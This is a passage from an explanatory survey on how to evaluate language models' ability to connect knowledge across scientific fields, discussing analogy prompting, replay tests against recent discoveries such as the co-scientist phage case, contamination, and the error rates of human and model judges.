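These differences are not hint effects in the sense used so far. Shen and colleagues measured whether answers were novel, not whether the models found a connection known to work, and they did not check which facts the models knew. Answers to the two prompts that request other fields also took two model calls each instead of one, so some of the improvement could come from extra computation.

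Despite their low novelty rate, the models apparently do bring in methods from other fields even when no one asks them to look outside biomedicine. In that setting, Claude, again acting as the judge, extracted an analogy with a different field from 93 of its own 250 answers, 104 of GPT's and 108 of Gemini's. It rated the distance between the fields at only 2.3 to 3.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 to 7.5 when the models built an analogy first. Most of the methods seem to come from nearby fields and to be ones that biologists already use. A user who wants to predict a protein's shape is usually better served by AlphaFold, the established tool, than by something new.

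"Novel" here means that a language model read ten related papers and found no previous use of the method on the problem. These judgements may be unreliable, but even a perfect judge would count as novel a method that nobody had tried because it obviously would not work.

Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, each with one from the analogy setting and one from the setting that requested another field. They judged the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time. But they considered only 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others, and they agreed much less about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable.

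A rough calculation suggests the analogies were still worthwhile. If novelty and reasonableness were unrelated, about 34% of Claude's analogy-based answers would be both novel and reasonable (0.504 × 0.67), compared with 19% when the prompt only asked for another field (0.216 × 0.86). The true advantage is probably smaller, since the strangest ideas are likely to be the most novel and the least reasonable.

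### Four ideas put into practice

Shen and colleagues also had a coding agent implement one promising idea for each of four other biomedical problems. For these problems, they searched for solutions with Perplexity Deep Research, which finds and cites sources, instead of the original models, which sometimes invented papers and code.

The first problem was to predict how individual cells respond to a drug. Existing methods captured only the average response. The system compared cells to consumers who react differently to the same economic policy and proposed finite mixture models, which treat a population as a blend of subgroups. Adding these models to an existing method cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, with little loss in other measures. The mixture models alone were much worse than the existing method at predicting the direction of the average response.

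For signals between cells, an analogy with radio receivers led to a method that tests whether a response rises above background noise. This method scored best of 15 on one of two measures. For DNA-like molecules used as drugs, the system borrowed an idea from chess programs, which value a piece partly by the square it is on. Scoring short sequences by their position improved a simple model in 11 of 12 comparisons. With another set of features added, the model matched or beat the best published result in four.

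The remaining problem was detecting how one half of a mouse's brain influences the other when each half's past activity hides the effect. An analogy with network traffic led to PCMCI, a method for finding causes in data recorded over time. Its estimates agreed fairly well with the published method's (a correlation of 0.73). The two methods predicted the mouse's behaviour about equally well, but neither was clearly better than chance.

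So ideas produced this way can work. The trials do not show that the analogies improved them, because nobody implemented solutions from the other two settings for comparison. Some of the analogies also seem unnecessary. Finite mixture models and PCMCI are general statistical methods, and a statistician could have suggested either without thinking of consumers or network traffic.

The people who wrote the problems had also partly solved them. For example, they told the system that its models learned only the average and that it needed the full range of responses. Describing a difficulty that precisely is already a step towards finding the method. It is like working out, in Gick and Holyoak's fortress story, that the whole force cannot take one road.

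### The same few fields

Variety matters because a model that keeps returning to the same fields will miss an idea from any other. Shen, Druckmann and Zou measured variety with the *Vendi Score*, the effective number of different items in a set. If the answers fall into groups that are identical within and unrelated to each other, and pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the score is:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

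If 45 of 50 answers came from computer science and 5 from ecology, the score would be about 1.4, even though two fields appear. The full measure also accounts for the partial similarity between real answers.

Requesting another field raised the novelty rate a great deal but barely increased the variety of fields. The models moved outside biomedicine but tended to choose the same few fields. Across 150 answers per problem from all three models, the variety score for fields was 2.6 with no field mentioned, 2.8 with another field requested, and 5.7 with an analogy first. The corresponding scores for solutions were 5.8, 8.3 and 15.9. Gemini used fewer fields when asked for another one, 3.2 on average instead of 4.1. Building an analogy raised its average to 15.4, but GPT's only to 4.5.

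Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, which asked ten models to make up ten analogies for each of a set of ordinary sentences. Even when the prompt encouraged variety, each set of ten analogies fell into only about two subject groups on average. Grok-4.5 had the highest average, at 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used subjects such as books and quiet rivers. A language model did the grouping, but people agreed with it in 95% of the cases they checked.

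Everyday sentences may invite clichés that a technical problem would not, so the figure of two groups may not apply to science. The overlap between models is probably the more useful warning. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues found that several models produced very similar sets of analogies, especially Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who asks five models the same question may therefore get much less than five times the variety of asking one. The researchers also found that existing ways of increasing variety often made the analogies worse.

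### Rarely or never

A model that doesn't propose the right idea may produce it once in fifty attempts or not at all. A single answer can't distinguish these cases, but repeated sampling can, as it does for single facts. If each fresh run has probability p of producing the connection, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has a 2% chance of making a connection in each run, the connection will turn up at least once in ten runs only 18% of the time, but in 50 runs 64% of the time and in 200 runs 98% of the time. A set of runs without a success can't show that the system never makes the connection, only that it does so less often than that number of runs could detect. Using a 95% confidence limit, the true rate could still be as high as 26% after ten runs without a success, about 6% after 50, and 0.3% after 1,000.

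Repeated runs also show whether a model keeps solving the same items. In the invented turbine test, the model solved 50 of 200 items without a hint. It might solve the same 50 every time and never solve the others, or it might have a 25% chance on every item. Ten runs per item would separate these possibilities, because the model would solve only 25% of the items at least once in the first case and about 94% in the second. A model that always solves the same 50 needs better retrieval or a hint, whereas one that solves nearly every item occasionally already produces the connections and mostly needs a person or program to pick them out.

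Adding a hint to the items a model never solves helps explain why it fails. If the model never mentions ultrasound in 1,000 runs, but explains the seal failures in most runs when the prompt includes "Consider work in acoustics", it can use the connection but doesn't find it from the problem alone.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated runs, so the evaluator has to run the control items just as many times and compare the success and false-alarm rates per run, instead of counting an item as solved after one success.

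Shen, Druckmann and Zou's 50 answers per problem would suit this kind of analysis, because each problem came from a paper that used an idea from a particular field. They report how varied the answers were, but not how many drew on that field. Counting those answers for each setting would separate problems where the models rarely used the field from those where they never did in 50 attempts.

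## Testing against discoveries the model has not read

When a model proposes an idea from another field, an evaluator usually can't tell whether it would work without running an experiment. A replay test avoids this problem by using a discovery that scientists have already made but that the model has not read about. It has four steps:

1. Choose a discovery that became public after the model's training data ends.
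2. Write a brief containing only what scientists knew before the discovery.
3. Ask the model for a hypothesis, or a ranked list of them, without giving it access to anything published later.
4. Compare its answer with the published finding.

If language models had existed in 1985, an evaluator could have given one the medical literature up to that year, asked what might help Raynaud's patients, and compared its answer with Swanson's 1986 paper. A match would have been good evidence that the model could find an unpublished connection worth testing. Two-hop questions and novelty ratings can't provide this evidence.

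### Why Swanson's discoveries no longer work

Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) reports that for more than three decades, developers of literature-search programs mostly tested them on Swanson's fish oil and magnesium links and a few similar cases. These cases are a real test for a program that only counts words in the articles it receives, because a developer can leave out everything published after the discovery. But a handful of cases, nearly all from biomedicine, can't show which of two good programs is better.

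Leaving later articles out of the prompt doesn't help with a language model, because its training data already covers Swanson's work. Elicit calls this look-ahead bias and notes that there is no reliable way to make a trained model forget part of its training data. A developer could train a new model only on old text, but this would cost too much for most academic groups. Evaluators therefore use recent discoveries.

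An earlier method, time-sliced evaluation, counts a discovery whenever two terms first appear together after a chosen date. This provides far more test cases, but most are trivial, such as the first paper to mention a disease alongside "inflammation". Newer benchmarks compare whole hypotheses with published findings.

### DBench-Bio

Any fixed set of questions goes out of date once developers train new models on the papers behind it. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DBench-Bio, a benchmark that collects new abstracts every month from leading journals in 12 areas of biomedicine. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns the main finding of each abstract into a question and a reference answer, then removes pairs that are unclear, off-topic or about a minor detail. The first two sets contain 4,231 questions from December 2025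 and 3,791 from January 2026.

The tested models are given the question but not the abstract. DeepSeek-V3.2 compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 5. Three biologists also graded a sample, and a statistical test supported using DeepSeek-V3.2's scores in place of theirs. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions and was one of the models tested, so it scored its own answers.

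Yang and colleagues describe every model's scores as low. OpenAI's GPT-5 series led in nearly every area, and all the models did noticeably worse in mathematical and computational biology. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 but made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-4.7. Letting GPT-5-Mini search PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, barely helped, while scaffolds that combined search with several rounds of reasoning did better. The reasoning models scored above 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Yang and colleagues conclude that current models know the basics but struggle to derive new knowledge from them.

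The questions may explain much of the low scores. One asks how SYB-1, a protein from a fish, strengthens immunity. The reference answer lists laboratory results, including which enzymes the protein affects, that seem impossible to derive from earlier papers. Another question asks how cancer cells evade the immune system. Its reference answer includes mechanisms that biologists have known about for years, so the question hardly tests discovery. To measure how well models make connections, an evaluator would have to keep only the findings that earlier papers implied, and have experts identify those papers.

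### Matching hypotheses with any later paper

*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) reports a replay of the literature on 50 machine learning topics, without set questions. For each topic, a system read papers in two-month batches, proposed hypotheses, and scored a hit if a later paper matched one. It had hits on 36 topics, compared with 15 for a baseline that put all the papers into one prompt. On average, the matching paper appeared about 404 days after the point the system had reached in the literature when it proposed the hypothesis.

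With 50 topics, the gap of 42 percentage points between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how hard the hits were to come up with. One hypothesis combined four papers from before November 2024, and a matching paper appeared 15 months later. At least two of the four papers described variations on the same way of training models on human preferences, so the hypothesis connected ideas within a single field. Many researchers in such a busy area read the same recent papers, and someone will probably publish the more obvious combinations soon.

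### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known replay used a still-secret finding about *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or *capsid*, which contains its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and determines which kinds the phage can enter. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial genomes and use phages to spread. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but has no genes for tails. Most tails fit only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs occur in many species, and for years nobody knew how they got there.

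Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that an infected cell bursts and releases capsids without tails, which then join up with spare tails from unrelated phages outside the cell. The same capsid can enter different bacterial species depending on which tail it picks up.

In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa, a structural biologist, explained why this took so long to discover. Like other phage biologists, they had assumed that whatever came out of a burst cell was already a complete particle. In some experiments, the islands copied and packaged their DNA but never reached new bacteria, so the team concluded that those bacteria lacked the right receptor. Then a student deleted the phages in a strain of *E. coli* one at a time.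 Deleting one of them stopped all transfer even though the island was still active, which suggested that one phage activated the island and another supplied the tails.

The team kept the finding secret so they could patent it. Meanwhile, Costa had been trying out Google's AI co-scientist, a scaffold in which copies of the company's Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It gave him five hypotheses on another question, but testing even the best one would have taken months. Penadés suggested asking it a question they had already answered. They asked it how cf-PICIs could exist in so many species, giving it a little background but none of their unpublished data.

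Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) say in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that this "precisely matched" the team's main discovery. The system also suggested studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The team already knew that these proteins determine which tails a capsid can use.

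Penadés gave a more qualified account to Cognitive Revolution. He said the system got the final picture right but missed many of the new ideas in his team's paper, including that capsids leave the cell without tails and acquire them outside. In a second round, the team asked how such particles could form, and he thought the reply was "crap".

New Scientist raised a different objection in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* The system had been given the team's 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. The system may therefore have found the right answer because it did not account for this restriction, which the researchers took seriously.

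Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits". He replies that he and his colleagues had all those bits for years and still missed the answer, because what they thought they knew about phages biased them. They also gave the same input to other AI systems, and none came close to the answer. If the brief had given it away, the other systems should have found it too.

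This is a reasonable reply, since Swanson also worked from published pieces. But the system's brief included a paper about stealing tails and a question about spreading between species, and the link between the two, that tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter, is textbook knowledge. Finding it is closer to recognition than to an unprompted connection, and all the pieces came from phage biology. Running the system without the 2023 paper would have shown how much it depended on that paper. Repeating the test with a current model would prove little, because the model has probably read about the result.

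A single case also can't provide a success rate. Penadés called this the perfect problem for the test because all the pieces were already available, and that isn't true of most research problems.

### How answers leak in

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answer, or a strong clue to it, in training data or in material the model can reach. Using secret findings largely prevents it, but few evaluators have access to hundreds of them. Most have to use published papers and rely on publication dates to judge whether the model could have read them.

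Nobody outside the developer knows exactly when a model's training data ends. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which compares generated hypotheses with later papers, uses the release month as the cutoff for two of its models and cautions that its dates do not identify what the models know. The safest rule is to use only papers that appeared after the model's release. DBench-Bio adopts this rule but doesn't fully follow it, because several of its models came out during the months it covers, including GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GLM-4.7 on 23 December. Training data usually ends well before release, so this probably had little effect on the scores.

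An evaluator can also ask the model about the test papers directly. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers asked five models about 10 later papers each and found no reliable recall. But 10 papers are too few to rule out that a model knows a sizeable share of the whole set, and models also store facts that they fail to produce when asked. *IdeaScientist* therefore presents its scores as performance with a controlled search cutoff and does not claim that the models had never read the papers.

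Comparing a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff gives indirect evidence of whether it relies on having read them. In *InquiTree* (2026), which tests AI agents on research problems taken from papers, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. *InquiTree* takes this as a sign that success on standard benchmarks may often depend on material the models have already read. But the later papers might also be harder. A better comparison would give the same papers to two similar models with different cutoffs and check whether the model with the later cutoff has a bigger advantage on papers that only it could have read than on the other papers.

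Related papers can leak information even if the test papers are absent from the training data. In pilot experiments for *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for research ideas, scores were substantially higher when the researchers did not separate training and test papers by date, probably because papers from the same period share many ideas.

Preprints and talks make publication dates unreliable. A paper in a December journal may have been online as a preprint since the spring, and its authors may have described the result at conferences before that. Yang and colleagues use the date a paper entered PubMed, which is closer to when it became public than the journal's official date but still misses earlier preprints. An evaluator can search preprint servers and patent databases for each finding, use the earliest date, and ask the authors about talks. This won't catch everything,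 because talks often leave only a title or short abstract, and a competing group may have published much the same finding in different words.

Web search during the test is easier to control. For the December questions, Yang and colleagues limited PubMed searches to papers from before 30 November. *BioDisco* (2025), which describes a system for generating biomedical hypotheses, also restricted PubMed access by date. Date filters work less well on the open web, because an old page may have been updated and a search result may quote a newer page. A saved copy of the literature from before the cutoff is safer, although it makes the test less like ordinary use. If the model needs live search, the evaluator can record every query and result and check them for the answer, but partial clues are easy to miss. Google's co-scientist could search the web, so Penadés's test relied mainly on the finding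 being secret.

### Questions written with hindsight

A question can give away a connection even if the model has never read the paper, because whoever writes the question knows what the researchers found. "How does fish oil help Raynaud's patients?" includes Swanson's connection and leaves the model to find only the intermediate link. DBench-Bio has many questions like this. For example, "How does Brusatol (BRU) inhibit gastric cancer progression?" names both the compound and the disease and presupposes that the compound works. This is closed discovery, and a model that answers correctly might never have connected the compound to the disease by itself.

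One solution is to have someone who hasn't read the finding write the question from earlier papers. Evaluators can also test the question by giving it to the model without the rest of the brief. If the model does nearly as well, either the wording gives the answer away or the model had already learned enough to work it out. Running the same test on a model with less knowledge of the subject can help distinguish the two.

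Control items also help. For example, an evaluator could ask how a compound inhibits gastric cancer when experiments have found that it does not. A model that readily invents a mechanism for this compound will sometimes be right by luck about a compound that does work. The test in *BioDisco* had no such controls because it left out pairs of unrelated terms, so a system that always proposed a relation would never have produced a false positive.

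These checks don't remove hindsight from the choice of problem. Evaluators choose problems that somebody has solved, and they tend to fill the brief with the papers that turned out to matter. Penadés's question was less affected by hindsight than most, because his team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. But the people who chose the background still knew the answer. An evaluator could reduce the hindsight by supplying every paper on the topic up to the cutoff, which would also make the model do more of the searching.

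### When a good answer counts as wrong

Leaks and hindsight make models look better than they are, but a replay can also make them look worse, because a model may propose a connection that differs from the published one but is just as good.

In Penadés's test, the co-scientist also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. A grader with only the published answer would have marked this wrong, but Penadés found it interesting enough that his group started testing it. He said they had never considered it, because they thought of these elements as satellites of phages and assumed they had to move with a phage. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) assesses all five of the system's top hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research.

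Some of the failures recorded in DBench-Bio may be errors of this kind. One question asks how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. A model answered, among other things, that melatonin inhibits the NF-κB pathway and increases the activity of the protein SIRT1. Yang and colleagues use this answer as an example of a failure because it gave general mechanisms instead of the paper's specific results. Yet the reference answer also says that melatonin reduces NF-κB and increases SIRT1. The model's other points may also be true, since the reference answer lists only what one study measured.

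Counting only the published connection could lower scores considerably. Suppose a model finds a valid connection on 40% of problems, and each problem has four valid connections that it is equally likely to find, only one of which was published. The model would score 10% on a replay. If nothing leaked and lucky matches were rare, a replay score would be a lower limit on how often the model finds valid connections.

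A looser rule for matches reduces this error but allows more matches by chance. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* accepts a match with any later paper on the topic. *DiscoveryRSI* goes further and counts a later paper if it contributes something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis, such as an experimental design or a measurement. Its collection has more than 16,000 works, so many sensible hypotheses will probably have at least one such paper. Chance matches also become more likely as a system proposes more hypotheses. To estimate how many chance matches to expect, an evaluator can generate the same number of hypotheses by combining earlier papers at random and apply the same rule to them.

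Another option is to give partial credit. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) tests models on papers from October 2025 and scores two steps separately: finding the earlier works that inspired each paper, and composing a hypothesis from them. A model can then get credit for finding the right works even if it combines them differently from the published paper, but it gets none for a good idea that starts from other works.

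Experts could also review every answer that doesn't match, without being told which hypothesis the paper supported. This would give credit for some good ideas, but the experts would have to judge connections that nobody has tested, and a replay is meant to avoid such judgments.

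## Judging proposed connections that have no answer key

To give credit for connections that nobody has published or tested, an evaluator needs a judge, either a person or another language model. Asking the judge whether a connection is "good" rarely works, because the word covers four separate questions:

- Is it true? Only an experiment, a proof or data can settle this, so a judge who reads a proposal can only estimate it.
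- Is it new? A search can find an earlier version but can't prove that none exists.
- Does it cross fields in substance? Each field has to contribute something that the explanation needs, and borrowed vocabulary isn't enough.
- Is it worth having? A true and new connection may be useless, and a false one may have been well worth testing.

| Proposal | True? | New? | Crosses fields in substance? | Worth having? |
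|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil may help Raynaud's patients, proposed in 1986 | For primary Raynaud's, according to one small trial | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| The same, proposed today | As above | No | Yes | No |
| Nikola Tesla's age at death equals radon's atomic number | Yes | Possibly | No, only a number matches | No |
| Bat deterrents are damaging turbine seals, at an invented site where the seals don't react to ultrasound | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, because switching off the deterrents is a cheap test |

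A proof that a computer has checked may still not be new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them had already appeared in the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI had addressed 13 Erdős problems. Five of the solutions seemed new, but the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. A proof checker can't detect earlier solutions, because it only compares a proof with a formal statement of the problem.

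### Why most accepted proposals can be wrong

Suppose a scaffold produces 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are sound, meaning they would pass all four questions. A fairly accurate judge might accept 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the rest. It would then accept 18 sound proposals and 499 unsound ones, so only 3.5% of the accepted proposals would be sound.

In general, let s be the share of proposals that are sound, a the share of sound proposals that the judge accepts, and f the share of the others that it accepts, called the *false-positive rate*. Then:

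Share of accepted proposals that are sound = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·f)

| Change to the example | Accepted | Sound among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 517 | 3.5% |
| The judge accepts every sound proposal | 519 | 3.9% |
| The false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.5% | 68 | 26.5% |
| The scaffold produces 200 sound proposals instead of 20 | 670 | 26.9% |

Nearly all of the proposals the judge accepts are unsound, so making sure it never missed a sound one would barely help. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level helps about as much as making the proposals ten times as likely to be sound.

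Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.5% would require testing it on about 600 unsound proposals and having it reject every one.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges have the original error rates and make their errors independently, requiring both to accept a proposal lets through about 16 sound and 25 unsound proposals, so 39% of the accepted proposals are sound.

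A wrong proof is usually easier to expose than a wrong hypothesis about a disease, but people still have to do some of the judging in mathematics. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding proofs, reports 3,800 automated attempts that produced a few hundred solutions. The team sent these to the researchers whose papers the problems came from, and notes that the system's results still need human assessment.

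### Ratings before and after the work

Expert ratings are the usual standard for judging ideas, but they can change a good deal once someone has tried the idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one randomly assigned idea each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the ideas alone. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change experimental details but not the method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10.

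| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures before the work and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, which is a firmer result.

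Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished paper could see the results, the missing comparisons and the cost. Six AI ideas were appealing partly because they included a human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with an automatic one. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion. Ratings of the proposals were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would be rated as finished papers. Most correlations between the two sets of ratings were weak, and the correlation for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative.

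All of these ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the drop may be larger or smaller for connections between distant fields. Such connections are probably harder to rate on paper, because few reviewers know both fields.

False positives can add a lot of testing time. At 103 hours each, testing all 517 accepted proposals in the earlier example would take about 53,000 hours, or nearly 3,000 for each sound one. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would reduce the time per sound proposal to about 390 hours.

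### Borrowing that reviewers missed

The fall in novelty is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what other people had already published. The first reviewers may have overlooked earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained copied material and to look for the source. Most of the 50 documents came from the same idea generator that Si and colleagues had used.

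For 12 of the documents (24%), the experts traced all or much of the method to a few earlier papers, and those papers' authors confirmed the match. The total was 18 (36%) including cases where the experts could not reach the authors. The experts rated only two documents completely original. The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious, since the authors they contacted sharply lowered the similarity score in four cases, but the 24% already accounts for these corrections.

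One proposal for measuring a model's uncertainty used a "resonance graph". It matched a 2023 paper step by step, except that the paper's term for the graph was "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are linked. The proposal took only the word "resonance" from physics. The method may well work, but it is neither new nor a connection between fields. Reviewers in the earlier study had missed the match, probably because they had no reason to look for a source.

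Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given both the proposal and its source, each identified about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the source, they identified 51% and 69%. As with analogies, finding the match was harder than recognising it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the results don't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy.

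The experts' scoring scale is a poor fit for connections between fields because it counted an uncredited mixture of two or three earlier works as plagiarism. Leaving out the credit is a fault, but combining earlier works is how connections are made. Both halves of the fish oil hypothesis were already in print, and Swanson checked citations for a paper that had joined them. A judge of a proposed connection should also look for a paper that joins the halves, since each half can be expected to appear separately.

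### Language models as judges

Most evaluators use language models as judges because experts would take too long to read thousands of proposals. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a check in which a professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas. At ten minutes each, 10,000 proposals would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Sternlicht and colleagues tested six such judges on submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference. The judges had to pick the more novel idea from each pair, which matched a paper that reviewers had praised as original with either a paper they had called unoriginal or an idea generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs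 with a generated idea, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points to below 50%.

Giving the judges related papers helped some and hurt others. One judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A judge that reasons this way would reject Swanson's hypothesis after finding the two literatures it connects.

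More searching and higher spending did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited literature search, cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with only five abstracts, and scored 11 points lower. Two systems built specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

This instability also affects comparisons between systems that generate ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. Shen, Druckmann and Zou found that analogies made ideas more novel, but that result came mainly from one model judge. A rise from 2% to 50% may well hold under a different prompt, but smaller differences between models or settings might not.

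Judges that score ideas individually instead of choosing between two have other problems. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 research ideas with expert novelty scores from 1 to 5. The models they tested gave much the same reasons as the experts but often different scores. Using the same ideas, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that scores from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, clustered in the middle of the scale. A judge that scores this way is of little use for picking 20 proposals out of 10,000. The scale also gives a 3, or "somewhat novel", to an idea that combines known approaches in a new way, so even a judge that applied it correctly would put many connections between fields in the middle.

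Model judges may also favour ideas written by models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared the research questions behind published computer science papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background literature. Across 50 pairs, one expert rated the published paper's question as less obvious 78% of the time, and a second expert did so 56% of the time. One model judge favoured GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and another did so 52% of the time. The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers.

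The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but with the model judges on only 22–40%. They agreed with each other mostly because both usually preferred the authors' questions. If each had preferred those questions just as often, but on randomly chosen pairs, they would still have agreed about 50% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that experts and models lean in opposite directions, but weak evidence that experts can reliably tell which individual questions are better.

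An evaluator can check a judge more directly by mixing in proposals whose outcome is known. Some would be real connections published after the judge's training data ends, and others would be plausible connections, also absent from that data, that experiments have refuted. The judge's acceptance rates for the two groups estimate a and f, at least for judgments of whether a connection is true.

### A test that could reject the connection

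A proposed connection is easier to judge when it comes with a test that could prove it wrong. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, include such a test in a record they call the *Transfer Object*. It is part of BLAZE, their system for coordinating AI agents and people on a research project. They argue that finding papers from several fields does not establish a connection, because fields that use similar terms can differ in their concepts, measurements and standards of evidence. The table illustrates the record's five parts with the fish oil hypothesis.

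| Part | What it records | Fish oil and Raynaud's |
|---|---|---|
| Source-field assumption | What has to be true in the original field | Dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous |
| Target mapping | What this corresponds to in the new field | The abnormally viscous blood of Raynaud's patients |
| Construct mismatch | Where the two fields may mean different things | Viscosity at body temperature may differ from viscosity in cold fingers |
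| Required evidence | What the new field needs before accepting the link | A controlled trial that separates primary from secondary Raynaud's |
| Rejection test | A result that would count against the link | Attacks in the cold start just as soon with fish oil as without it |

Given this record, the 1989 trial would have counted against the link for secondary Raynaud's and in favour of it for primary Raynaud's. The vaguer claim that fish oil "may help" is compatible with either result.

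Under BLAZE's rules, experts from both fields decide whether the concepts really match and what evidence is sufficient. The AI agents can't settle a disagreement between fields by voting or expressing confidence. BLAZE also screens hypotheses on six qualities, including novelty and feasibility, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Evaluators should treat the four questions about a connection the same way, because averaging the answers could let through a proposal that is new and exciting but false.

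Yao and colleagues say BLAZE's general ability to transfer ideas reliably between fields is still being validated. Their case studies examine how well the system documents and completes research, but not how many bad connections a Transfer Object catches. A model could also write a rejection test that its own proposal is almost certain to pass, so someone else should approve the test before anyone runs it.

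### When a score supports the claim

Even with a reliable judge, a high score may not show that a model combines knowledge. That depends on the test's *construct validity*, the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers often treat benchmark scores as if they were abilities, although contamination, errors in the answer key and small changes in wording can distort the scores.

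Psychologists deal with a similar problem by using many tests and estimating the ability behind them. With language models, however, larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the estimated ability may be little more than model size. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* tries to separate the two. In simplified form:

Ability = effect of model size + other differences between models

Score on a test = weight of that ability in the test × ability + measurement error

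Kearns fitted this model to a large set of leaderboard results. The model removed a dominant factor that seemed to reflect size, and it predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than an earlier method based on scaling trends.

To apply this approach to connections, an evaluator would need several types of test, such as problems built on invented facts, replays of recent discoveries and open-ended proposals. Among models of similar size, those that do well on one type should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these tests should also predict performance on a new connection test better than scores on equally difficult single-field tests do. Otherwise, the connection tests may only be measuring general ability.

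Using more tests averages out errors only if the errors differ from test to test. If five tests all use a judge that favours text written by models, the average will have the same bias. There is also too little data for this kind of analysis, because most tests of connections cover only a few models, and rarely the same ones.

In the meantime, a score can support a narrower claim. In the hypothetical turbine test, the model solved 50 of 200 items without a hint. That result would show that the model makes about a quarter of such connections when it knows both facts and has a problem to solve. If a model judge accepts half of a system's open-ended proposals, the result shows how often that judge accepts them with that prompt. To learn how many are sound, the evaluator also needs the judge's error rates.

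## Searching for connections when no problem is set

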